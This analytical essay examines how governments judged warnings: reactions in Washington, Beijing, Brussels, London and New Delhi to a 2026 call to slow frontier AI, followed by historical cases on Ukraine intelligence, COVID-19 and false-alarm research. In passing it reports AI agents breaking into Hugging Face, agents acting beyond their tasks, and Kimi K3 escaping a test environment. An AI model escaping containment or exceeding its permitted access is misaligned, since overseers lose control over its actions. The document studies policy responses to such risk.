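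Amodei also made requests that had little to do with runaway agents. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to act against chip smugglers and Chinese remote use of foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted action against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

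The same essay contained a warning to everybody and a plan for holding back one of the countries that would have to act on the warning. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed three days later, arguing that competition already gave companies a reason to build safely.

### Washington

Trump responded on 13 September, at a golf tournament in Ireland. According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he said that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". When a reporter asked later that day whether he was minimising the risks, he said "I'm not downplaying" and predicted that AI would do much more good than bad.

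He did not say which things wouldn't happen. He was answering questions about Amodei's call to slow down, so he probably meant the internet takeover or human extinction. In the remarks AsiaOne reported, he did not deny that the July break-in had happened.

Trump also suspected a motive behind the warning. According to the Chinese news report *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (Sina, 2026), he claimed that there was a sick conspiracy against AI and data centres and that only China would be pleased by it. The people giving the warning were mostly American, but he still treated it as serving a rival.

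Other American officials were more receptive. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but he told people not to panic and shared Trump's worry about losing ground to China. Hakeem Jeffries, the senior House Democrat, called for decisive action to slow development, citing the chief executives. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, expected White House meetings that week. By 19 September Trump had announced a US "AI Force" and planned to appoint an AI czar for regulation, according to a headline in Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

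### Beijing

The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, answered Amodei in an editorial on 13 September. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that the editorial called his essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed its real purpose was to curb Chinese AI and keep China out of global AI governance. The editorial's writers did not dismiss the danger of losing control of AI, and argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

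On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the call for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (English wording from Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026).

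Someone who read only the English word "fear-mongering" might have concluded that Guo thought people were exaggerating the danger of AI. His Chinese words, which Sina reprints, mean something closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Since the question included a quote from Amodei about the threat from China, Guo was at least as likely to be objecting to claims about China as to warnings about AI getting out of control.

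The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to elaborate and to say how China assessed the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. This time Guo said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must strengthen safeguards to stop it getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he also pointed out that Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of their AI safety framework on 14 September. Amodei's essay was only two days old by then, so Chinese authorities were almost certainly working on AI risk before it appeared. Guo did not take back his first answer, and he added that no single country or company could solve the problem alone.

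Chinese commentators expanded on the charge about motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that in the short term companies gain from making AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is, because this raises their importance and share price. Of these comments, Liu's comes closest to expressing disbelief, but he does not work for the foreign ministry, and he also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

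Stan reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked the essay. This is probably a mistake, because according to the Global Times article Stan cites, the ministry had spoken a few days before the essay appeared, in response to American accusations about distillation.

On 18 September, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) argued that a company that sincerely believed development should slow down would slow down itself. As evidence that Anthropic had not, the newspaper noted that the company was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, had signed enormous contracts for computing power, and had published the essay the day after its share plans became public. The article still described safety concerns about AI as legitimate.

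This is a fair test, and Anthropic later took a step towards meeting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. A delay costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but a suspicious reader could still say that a six-week delay cost Anthropic little.

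Westerners were suspicious too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the slowdown proposal regulatory capture, meaning that companies were seeking rules to protect themselves from competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, recommended taking the warning seriously without letting it entrench American companies or worsen the rivalry with Beijing. People can therefore believe the danger is real while distrusting whoever announces it.

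China had more reason than most governments to distrust the warnings. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic accuses the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack governments, and Chinese laboratories of keeping up through export-control loopholes and distillation. A government would find it hard to see a safety warning from that source as neutral. In The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, says Beijing sees an irony in Washington asking for cooperation while withholding the computing power that cooperation would need.

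### Brussels and London

The European Commission's first response was cautious. On 14 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU favoured innovation but required companies to prove their services were safe before operating there, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. He took no position on whether AI might escape control.

Two days later Ursula von der Leyen backed the slowdown in her annual address to the European Parliament. She told members that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it was time to slow down on models that improve themselves, and that if the developers thought so, "then we should be too". Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026) reports that she promised a meeting with the main laboratories but gave no date and named no companies. She also pledged closer cooperation on safety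 with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

Von der Leyen reasoned that the people who build AI know it best, so their warning counts as evidence. The Global Times drew the opposite conclusion, since those people also profit from what governments believe about AI. Both arguments have some force, and it is possible to accept both by giving the warning some extra weight for expertise and taking some off for self-interest.

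Supporting a slowdown was also easier for her because most of the companies that would have to slow down are American. Slower development of frontier AI would cost Europe less than it would cost the United States, and it might let European companies catch up. Under the cost-loss rule, a government would support a slowdown on fairly thin evidence if others paid for it. Her speech may therefore be weaker evidence of how probable she thinks a catastrophe is than it seems.

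Britain's clearest response was Andy Burnham's proposal for a Manchester Compact, more than eleven weeks after the essay. His warning about self-improving AI was close to Amodei's first concern. The British government also had direct evidence, which Washington and New Delhi may have lacked, because its own testing environment had failed to contain Kimi K3.

### New Delhi and the rest of the Global South

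On 21 September, unnamed officials at India's technology ministry told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that India was not at the frontier and was building applications for its own people, so it had no reason to pause its research. Business Standard, which carried the report, also quotes them as concerned about safety. They did not say that the forecasts were wrong.

The officials were more definite about incidents. When a reporter asked whether the government would tighten its reporting rules after recent cases of AI agents acting beyond their tasks, they replied that "an incident of this nature" already counted as a cyber incident that companies had to report, and that they were already tightening the deadlines and content requirements. They accepted that such events happen, and a ministry that already collects reports of agents misbehaving is better placed to understand an emergency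 alert.

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the technology minister, had said on 17 September that it was much easier to imagine how to keep nuclear technology safe, because it is physical, than how to keep AI safe. He was talking mostly about protecting users, but a minister who says this publicly may be open to evidence of a danger he has not thought of.

India might be more suspicious of an American request to disconnect something. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, then its newest model, and India began planning AI infrastructure under its own control, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's most senior civil servant, then asked Washington for assurances against abrupt cut-offs. If an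 American official called three months later to ask India to switch off servers, Indian officials could believe the warning about the runaway system and still wonder whether this was another cut-off.

Official responses from elsewhere in the Global South are hard to find. News agencies' accounts of the September dispute quote politicians and officials in Washington, Beijing, Brussels and New Delhi, but nobody from an African, Latin American or Southeast Asian government. Reporters may not have asked them, whereas Guo spoke about Amodei because Reuters and Bloomberg asked him. Kenya, Indonesia and Nigeria had accepted in Seoul in 2024 that models might evade human oversight, so their silence is weak evidence of disbelief.

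### Did earlier statements predict the reactions?

If national differences in perceived risk determine which governments believe a warning, a government's earlier statements about loss of control should predict its response in September.

| Government | Earlier official words on loss of control | Response to the September warnings | Did the earlier words predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (president) | Missing from the June 2026 order | Warnings concerned "things that won't happen" | Yes |
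| China | Fullest description of any government | Attacked the motive, then called for safeguards against loss of control | Not at first |
| European Union | Listed in the code for AI companies | Accepted the companies' warning | Yes |
| India | One line and two short passages | No reason to pause; agent incidents are reportable | Roughly |
| Britain | Signed at Bletchley and Seoul | Proposed an agreement on human control | Yes, but late |

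The record is better than China's behaviour alone would suggest. But the comparison is only between public statements, so a government that always talks up AI for political reasons would appear consistent in the table whatever its officials believed. Five governments are also too few to show a pattern, particularly when China, which builds the most advanced models outside the United States, does not fit.

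### Why Beijing and Washington are hard to read

In the United States, Trump dismissed the danger but less than two weeks later agreed to a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. One explanation is that he privately takes the danger more seriously than he says. He had reasons to sound relaxed, because an election was coming and he had heavily committed himself politically to data centres.

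The channel is weak evidence of private worry, though. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to resume talks on AI, and Reuters reported on 14 September that the two countries were already planning to discuss frontier AI safety that month. A channel also requires almost nothing from a government, so even one that thinks an incident very unlikely might agree to it. Evidence of what American officials said in private would settle the matter, but they have not published it.

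China's first response is better explained by who sent the warning than by how dangerous China considers AI. The best evidence is the treatment of Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that a more powerful species might eliminate humans. His warning was as alarming as anything Amodei wrote, yet he remained a leading figure in the association that represents China in international talks on AI safety. Amodei, an American executive who combined a similar fear with a request for chip controls, was accused of Cold War scheming. Guo's two answers also support this explanation, because he called for safeguards against loss of control once a reporter asked about AI risks without mentioning China's lead.

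The frameworks and Guo's second answer came from the government itself, so they are better evidence of what Chinese leaders think than Yao's status, which may show only that officials tolerate a famous scientist. If the leadership had found loss of control ridiculous, it could easily have said so in September, when it had a strong incentive to discredit Amodei, but it attacked his motives instead.

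The sender's identity explains Trump's response less well. Amodei runs an American company, yet Trump rejected a forecast of his that von der Leyen accepted. Governments judge forecasts and incident reports differently, and that probably matters more here. All the open dismissals in September were of forecasts or proposals, and none of the officials quoted above disputed a specific break-in. Trump's "won't happen" was about the future, so he could have said it while believing that OpenAI's agents did get into Hugging Face.

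Bayes' rule would also lead us to expect this. Suppose a chief executive who believed in the danger would publish such an essay in 6 cases out of 10, and one who only wanted to hamper competitors or excite investors would do so in 3 out of 10. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a government that put the danger at 1% before reading the essay would put it at about 2% afterwards. A ratio this low does not imply that the author is dishonest. Forecasts are easier to make without good evidence than admissions of a break-in, and nobody can check the forecasts yet. Amodei's period of 6 to 12 months runs from March to September 2027.

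Governments took incident reports more seriously than forecasts, which is encouraging for an emergency alert because it would report something under way. But they may also distrust an alert because of who sent it. A Chinese official who received an American alert would be hearing from the government that restricts China's access to chips, and Beijing's first reaction to Amodei shows how quickly a request for restrictions can draw attention away from the danger. It would be better for the sender to leave export controls, and anything else it wants from the recipient, out of the alert.

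### How an alert would differ

All the warnings of 2026 came from companies, their employees or tests, rather than from one government to another through an official channel. A government that issued a false alert would damage its relations with every recipient, so recipients might take an official message more seriously than an executive's essay. They could also be more suspicious of it, because governments spy on and sabotage each other in ways that AI companies usually don't.

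Nobody asked a state to switch anything off either. The July break-in was over by the time it became public, and other governments could accept OpenAI's account without having to act on it. People believe things more readily when belief requires nothing of them. If OpenAI had reported that its agents were still running in Mumbai and asked India to disconnect a data centre, officials there might have looked much harder for reasons to doubt it. Agreeing with Amodei was harder for Beijing in September, because it could have seemed to mean accepting his export controls as well.

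The public replies also came from politicians and spokesmen, while an alert would go first to technical staff, whose opinions nobody reported. These replies changed quickly. The Commission went from a general remark about product safety to support for a slowdown in two days, and the Chinese foreign ministry went from discussing threat narratives to discussing safeguards against loss of control in one day. A delay of a day or two does no harm in an argument about policy, but the sender in the imagined case needed an answer by ten o'clock the same morning.

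## Past alerts that governments disbelieved

Twice since 2020, many governments received the same urgent and correct warning, but only some believed it. On 30 January 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease later named COVID-19 an international emergency. From November 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Russia would invade Ukraine. Governments had weeks or months to decide whether to believe each warning, so there is a record of what changed their minds.

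### What Washington and London shared about Ukraine

By October 2021 American spies had penetrated Russia's political leadership, intelligence agencies and armed forces, and had found that Vladimir Putin was preparing a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Espreso's *Five takeaways from The Post's examination of the road to war* (2022) reprints these findings from a Washington Post investigation. In early November President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to tell the Russians that Washington knew their plans, according to the BBC's *Ukraine*.

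Biden also wanted allies to accept an invasion as a "plausible possibility", so that they would start planning for one. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024), in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, describe how Biden's officials declassified intelligence unusually fast to persuade the allies. By December 2021 journalists had seen an American estimate that Russia had 70,000 troops near the border and could have 175,000 there early in 2022. Private satellite companies published pictures of the build-up, so anyone could check that part of the warning.

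Allies could not check how Washington knew what Putin intended. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) explains that the administration had to weigh its goals against the risk of exposing its sources and methods. This secrecy affected Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, in November, when a senior official in Washington told him to start digging trenches. "We asked for details; there were none," he recalled in the Post investigation, as quoted by a user of the French site Seenthis.

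The US warning that Russia would attack Ukraine also became firmer over time. In December 2021, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Putin had not decided whether to attack. Biden did not say he was convinced of an attack until the week before the invasion on 24 February 2022.

### Why Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted it

French military intelligence, the DRM, agreed with the Americans about the Russian troops but disagreed about whether Putin would use them, and thought that any attack would wait for better weather. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later told Le Monde that the Americans had been right. His own services had thought that conquering Ukraine "would have a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other ways to bring down Ukraine's president (Euronews, 2022).

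The French were right that invading Ukraine would bring Russia heavy losses. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But Putin did not expect such losses, and his advisers were afraid to correct him. Gustafson and colleagues call the French error mirror imaging, which means assuming that an adversary reasons as you do.

As in Zlotnick's example of an army on a border, the build-up could not show whether Putin would invade, because a convincing bluff also needs troops. To use invented figures, if an analyst gave an invasion a 10% chance and Putin would mass such a force in every invasion and in 80% of bluffs, seeing the troops should raise the probability only to about 12%. American analysts paid attention to supplies of blood moving towards the border, since blood spoils and a bluff hardly needs it. If Putin would send blood in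 90% of invasions and 10% of bluffs, seeing it would raise the probability from 12% to about 56%.

Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was ready to attack but had not decided to, which was close to the American view at the time. Shortly before the invasion, he reportedly told Burns that it would not happen. He was in Kyiv for talks when it began. Kahl has since said that he knew the trip was dangerous, but he probably would not have gone if he had expected an invasion that morning, so the trip is better evidence that his disbelief was sincere than anything he told journalists.

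Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had seen American and British assessments as well as those of his own staff. Until the last moment he thought Putin was bluffing, according to an intelligence adviser close to him. Many Ukrainian officials expected more fighting in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces had fought since 2014, and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. When the attack came from there, Russian forces outnumbered the defenders 12 to 1.

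Zelensky also had reasons to play down any worry he felt. He complained to Biden in January that talk of invasion was causing panic in the markets, and estimates of the economic damage exceeded $15 billion. He later said that if people had fled in chaos before the invasion, Russia would have devoured the country. His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, pressed for faster mobilisation but met political barriers. Disbelief and the harm that acting on the warnings might do were both reasons to hold back, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered to Zelensky.

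### Low priors or the memory of Iraq?

In 2003 the United States justified invading Iraq with claims about weapons of mass destruction that turned out to be false. France and Germany opposed the war, and the Post investigation found that both governments still remembered the claims in 2021. That distrust would have made them treat American intelligence as weaker evidence, whatever they thought of Putin.

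| Recipient | Position on Iraq in 2003 | Response to the Ukraine warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Joined the invasion, with flawed intelligence of its own | Believed them and helped to issue them |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Supported the United States | Believed them |
| Poland | Joined the invasion | Promised Ukraine weapons on 1 February 2022 |
| France | Opposed the invasion | DRM doubted them until the evening before |
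| Germany | Opposed the invasion | Foreign intelligence chief doubted them to the end |
| Ukraine | Sent troops to the occupation | President doubted them to the end |

Five of the six rows fit the Iraq explanation, but the Baltic states and Poland also had long experience of rule or domination by Moscow and little reason to assume that severe consequences would deter it. Ukraine is the exception. It had no grievance over Iraq and more reason than any other country to fear Russia, yet its leaders disbelieved the warning. A low prior estimate of the chance of invasion was therefore enough to cause disbelief on its own.

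The French record supports the same conclusion. Burkhard attributed his services' mistake to what they had expected of Putin. That is a politer explanation than distrust of an ally, so his word alone is weak evidence. However, the DRM never disputed the American troop counts, and it finally changed its mind because of intelligence from NATO allies, which a service that suspected those allies of inventing evidence would be unlikely to do. The memory of Iraq probably made the French less willing to believe the claim about Putin's intentions, which outsiders could not check, but they seem to have disbelieved it mainly because they already thought an invasion unlikely.

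The governments that believed the warnings could also check more for themselves. Britain had its own intelligence on Russian intentions, and British officials noticed that units from a large exercise in 2021 had stayed in Belarus with their ammunition instead of going home. Estonia's foreign intelligence service estimated for itself that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision. *‘Only Brits and Balts were onboard’* (2022), from the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT, reports that only Britain and the Baltic states heeded the warnings of a full-scale war. Poland is not among them, and its promise of weapons shows that it took the danger seriously but not that it expected an attack on Kyiv.

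### What changed the doubters' minds

On the evening of 23 February, about sixteen weeks after Burns flew to Moscow, the DRM accepted that Russia would invade. Kahl and Zelensky did not believe it until the invasion began a few hours later.

Better evidence might have helped, within limits. If the intelligence that persuaded the DRM concerned final orders, nobody could have supplied it in November, because those orders did not exist yet. The United States could have told Kuleba more about why it expected a large attack, at some risk to its sources. It could also have been more careful with dates. Officials thought an invasion on 20 January likely, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February. Kahl later said that the British and Americans had got the timing wrong earlier. The Estonians gave a date only for Russian readiness, treating the decision to attack as Putin's, and their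 forecast held up.

Washington had more success when it asked allies to plan for an invasion without asking them to agree that one was likely. Sullivan recalled offering sceptical allies a bargain, in which the United States would take diplomacy seriously if they took military planning seriously. An ally that thought an invasion unlikely could accept this, since under the cost-loss rule planning was worthwhile even at a low probability. Western governments were then able to impose heavy sanctions within days of the attack.

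Those who correctly believed that Russia would invade Ukraine also made a serious mistake, because they overestimated what the invasion would achieve. American officials thought Kyiv could easily fall, and one of Ukraine's top security officials remembers hearing that the country would last four or five days. Analysts may have been overcompensating for Afghanistan, where they had failed to foresee how quickly the government would collapse in 2021. The sender of an AI alert could make the same mistake, so a recipient should judge separately whether a system is loose and how much damage it could do.

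### The COVID-19 declaration

When the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, 18 countries outside China had reported 98 cases. A week earlier, its expert committee had split over whether to declare one. *COVID-19* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021), a review the WHO's member states requested, concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January.

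The committee said on 30 January that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. It recommended no travel restrictions. The Panel criticised the international rules for emphasising what governments should not do more than what they should do. In this respect the WHO's alert was weaker than the imagined AI alert, a plain request for one action by a stated time.

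A minority of governments acted within weeks, and a few did so before they had any confirmed cases. Of the 28 countries the Panel studied closely, China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam tried to contain the virus aggressively. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February 2020. Many other countries did not begin concerted action until March, and the Panel called February "a lost month".

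Some governments acted in one way and delayed in another. On 31 January the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, which went further than the WHO advised, but it then failed for weeks to provide enough tests. World Politics Review counts the United States among the worst performers.

The Panel gave two reasons for the delay. Most countries did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less costly than acting while the consequences were uncertain. Only the failure to appreciate the threat is a form of disbelief.

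Harvard Gazette's *Experts urge global reform before deadlier pandemic emerges* (2021) reports the Panel's view that the pandemic was preventable, since several countries that acted straight after the declaration had few deaths. The comparison is suggestive, but the countries also differed in other ways. New Zealand is a remote island nation, and much of East and South-East Asia had been through the SARS epidemic of 2003. SARS made a dangerous coronavirus easier to believe in, and it also left behind agencies and procedures that helped governments respond quickly. The Panel's comparison cannot separate these two effects.

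### Britain's lost month

Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister at the time, later explained his reasoning to a public inquiry. *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (Johnson, 2023) lists five earlier WHO emergencies: swine flu in 2009, polio and Ebola in 2014, Zika in 2016, and Ebola again in 2019. None had affected Britain much, so he was "not unduly alarmed". He also remembered that predictions about mad cow disease in the 1990s, and a bird flu scare while he was mayor of London, had come to little.

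Johnson now calls this "fallacious inductive logic". The past emergencies were real, and Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, so they were false alarms only for Britain. They were also weak evidence that the next emergency would spare Britain. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of past hits and two to the number of trials before dividing. After five emergencies with no hits, it gives a 1 in 7 chance, or about 14%, that the next one would hit Britain.

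His officials gave him a similar figure. The briefing for his cabinet meeting on 31 January put the likelihood of the "reasonable worst case" at about 10%. If extra protective equipment and tests had cost £1 billion and would have averted £50 billion of harm in that case, the action threshold would have been 2%, far below the government's own estimate. Johnson lists stocks of equipment and a check on testing capacity among the things he would have arranged at once if he had understood the virus, but he did not need to think a disaster probable to arrange them.

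He did think that others had preparations in hand. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that all four governments in the United Kingdom relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was ready. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, judged February a lost month. Britain is only a partial example of disbelief, because its leaders not only underestimated the threat but also overestimated their defences, which made waiting look safe.

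Johnson's mood changed in the last week of February, after large outbreaks in Italy, South Korea and Iran. He asked to chair the government's emergency committee and did so on 2 March. He announced the first lockdown on 23 March, 53 days after the WHO's declaration. By then Britain had many cases of its own.

*How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, concludes that governments took serious action only after cases at home had risen dramatically. Many acted around 11 March 2020, when the WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic. The WHO's emergency rules did not define that word, and by then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. It is impossible to say how much the word influenced governments beyond the effect of the case numbers.

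Stronger evidence earlier could have helped on one point, the spread of the virus by people without symptoms. Governments did not know about this in January, and Johnson says he would have done many things differently if he had. The Panel thinks the WHO could have told countries to assume from the start, as a precaution, that the virus was spreading between people. But much of the evidence was already available. On 4 February the WHO reported more than 20,000 cases in China, and ten days later England's chief medical officer told the British cabinet that up to half the population might fall ill if the virus became widespread. Outbreaks in other countries made ministers apply those facts to their own countries.

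### Did the 2009 pandemic slow the response?

The WHO had also declared an emergency over swine flu in 2009, but that pandemic was milder than experts had feared. PharmTech's *H1N1 pandemic vastly overrated* describes a report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, in which the British politician Paul Flynn accused the WHO, EU agencies and national governments of wasting public money and frightening people needlessly. Critics also alleged that drug companies had pressured the WHO's advisers. *Contestation and the Council of Europe*, a chapter in a book on the episode, traces part of the dispute to the need to act on a threat when evidence was scarce.

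The death toll of 18,449 in LSE (2020) includes only laboratory-confirmed deaths. Scientists led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the pandemic killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people. Ordinary seasonal flu kills roughly as many in a year, so the pandemic was still mild compared with what governments had planned for.

It seems natural that governments would pay less attention to an organisation that had cried wolf. Bourrier and Deml, in *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime*, review the literature and suggest that the experience of 2009 influenced the first weeks of 2020, but they offer this as a hypothesis. Three pieces of evidence count against the claim that the charge of exaggeration was a major cause of delay:

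- South Korea, Singapore and other countries that acted quickly in 2020 had received the same warning from the WHO in 2009 and could read the same criticism afterwards.
- Bourrier and Deml name the United States as an exception to the general view that governments had overreacted in 2009, yet it did badly in 2020.
- In February 2020 there was a growing clamour for the WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. People who thought the organisation always exaggerated would have had little reason to care which word it used.

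Johnson's statement fits this too. He mentions swine flu as one of several scares that had passed Britain by, but he does not accuse the WHO of overstating it. He says he does not remember seeing the WHO's advice at the time.

There is better evidence that the mildness of the 2009 pandemic did harm. According to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, Hallett found that it had "lulled" Britain into a false sense of security. The government's next pandemic plan, in 2011, assumed that a new virus would behave like flu and that officials would manage its spread without trying to suppress it. The memory of 2009 may also have made governments more willing to let their stocks of equipment run down. France and the United States had badly depleted their stockpiles by about 2013, partly because of budget cuts after the financial crisis.

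An emergency alert about AI could have a similar lasting effect. If the first alert concerned a system that did little damage, governments might base their plans on harmless escapes, even if nobody accused the sender of exaggerating.

### How well the cases carry over

Both warnings were correct, so these cases make the doubters look worse than a fairer sample would. France and Germany also doubted American intelligence about Iraq in 2003, and they were right. The 2020 and 2022 cases are therefore not enough to show that governments should believe urgent warnings.

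Precedents helped some governments and misled others. SARS prepared South Korea for COVID-19, while the war in the Donbas led Ukrainian officials to look in the wrong place and swine flu led British planners to expect flu. A large loss of control of an AI system has no precedent, and the nearest event is the OpenAI breakout of July 2026. Officials without a suitable precedent will probably rely on a different kind of event, such as a criminal hack.

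Governments that received the 2020 and 2022 alerts also had established agencies whose job was to judge the danger. Estonia could count Russian units itself, and many health ministries had laboratories that could test for the virus within weeks. Few governments have people who can judge whether an AI system is acting on its own. France's military intelligence service had the skills to assess a military threat, but still defended itself by saying that its task was to report on operations, "not on premeditation". A national cyber agency might likewise decide that its job was only to look for intruders and did not include judging an AI system's motives.

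An AI alert would have an important advantage, though, because the sender in the imagined case is reporting something that has already happened, while the Americans were forecasting a decision that Putin could postpone or cancel. The evidence is also on the recipient's territory from the beginning, so the second government's technicians can look at the servers on the first morning. Britain had to wait for the virus to spread before it saw the danger at home. The technicians still have to know what to look for, and the sender allows less than six hours, whereas the DRM needed sixteen weeks to change its mind and Britain needed 53 days to order a lockdown.

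Both senders were also on fairly good terms with most of the recipients. The United States was warning allies and a partner, and nearly every country belongs to the WHO. An American alert to China, or a Chinese one to the United States, would meet much more suspicion. A closer parallel is the American warning to Russia in March 2024 that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. On 7 March the US embassy publicly told Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours. On 19 March Putin called Western warnings of this kind "outright blackmail", and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

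Washington had little to gain from a false warning, but Russia was at war with Ukraine, which the United States was arming. The 48 hours given in the warning had also passed without an attack, as had the dates that Biden's officials gave for the invasion of Ukraine. The head of Russia's security service later complained, as Kuleba had, that the information was too general. American officials told the Washington Post that they had named the concert hall to Russia.

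## Experiments and exercises on how people respond to warnings

For two weeks after the United States warned Moscow in March 2024, the warning seemed mistaken. A warning that seems mistaken may make people slower to act on the next one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Most studies of the effect concern weather warnings, and most find it small or absent. Experiments on how officials read messages from other governments are rarer, and tests of messages about AI have used members of the public rather than officials.

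### Tornadoes, floods and missiles

According to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015), about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. The worried recipient in the earlier example gave a foreign alert a 34% chance of being true, which is similar to the roughly 25% chance that a tornado warning is correct.

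The strongest evidence that false alarms do harm comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared parts of the United States with high and low false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004. Simmons and Sutter estimated that, other things being equal, a tornado would kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. The effect is large, but casualties are an indirect measure of whether people believed a warning or acted on it.

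Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. They estimated that a 10-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds by more than half, although people who make plans are probably more inclined to act anyway.

In the same survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict what its residents believed. People are unlikely to distrust warnings because of a record they don't know about, so some other difference between counties may explain part of the result. When asked to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few said the forecasters had lied, which suggests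 that some people suspect the sender even when it is the weather service.

Later surveys disagree. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found, in a survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, that the share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. The sample was poorly suited to detecting an effect, because almost nine in ten warnings were false in the average respondent's county, and about 30% of respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but their impressions were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms.

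A sender of AI alerts might therefore seem more or less prone to exaggeration than it is. Explaining mistakes seems to help. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) summarises the research as finding that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response if they understand the basis for the warning.

People may also forgive false alarms about some dangers more readily than others. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards. Most still intended to follow earthquake alerts, but they were less tolerant of a false earthquake alert than of a false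 missile alert. Israelis had lived with almost daily missile alerts for a year, and this was the country's first public earthquake alert. An AI alert would be at least as unfamiliar, so recipients might judge a mistaken one harshly.

Mobile phone data from Ukraine show what people did during alerts, without relying on their memories or intentions. *Civil response to government alerts declines during Russian invasion of Ukraine* tracked 17 million mobile devices through more than 3,000 air-raid alerts and found that people moved quickly to shelter but responded less as the war went on. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) estimates that the alerts and the public's response prevented up to 45% of casualties in the first months. The decline in response need not mean disbelief, since people who are sure that missiles are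 coming can still grow tired of sheltering.

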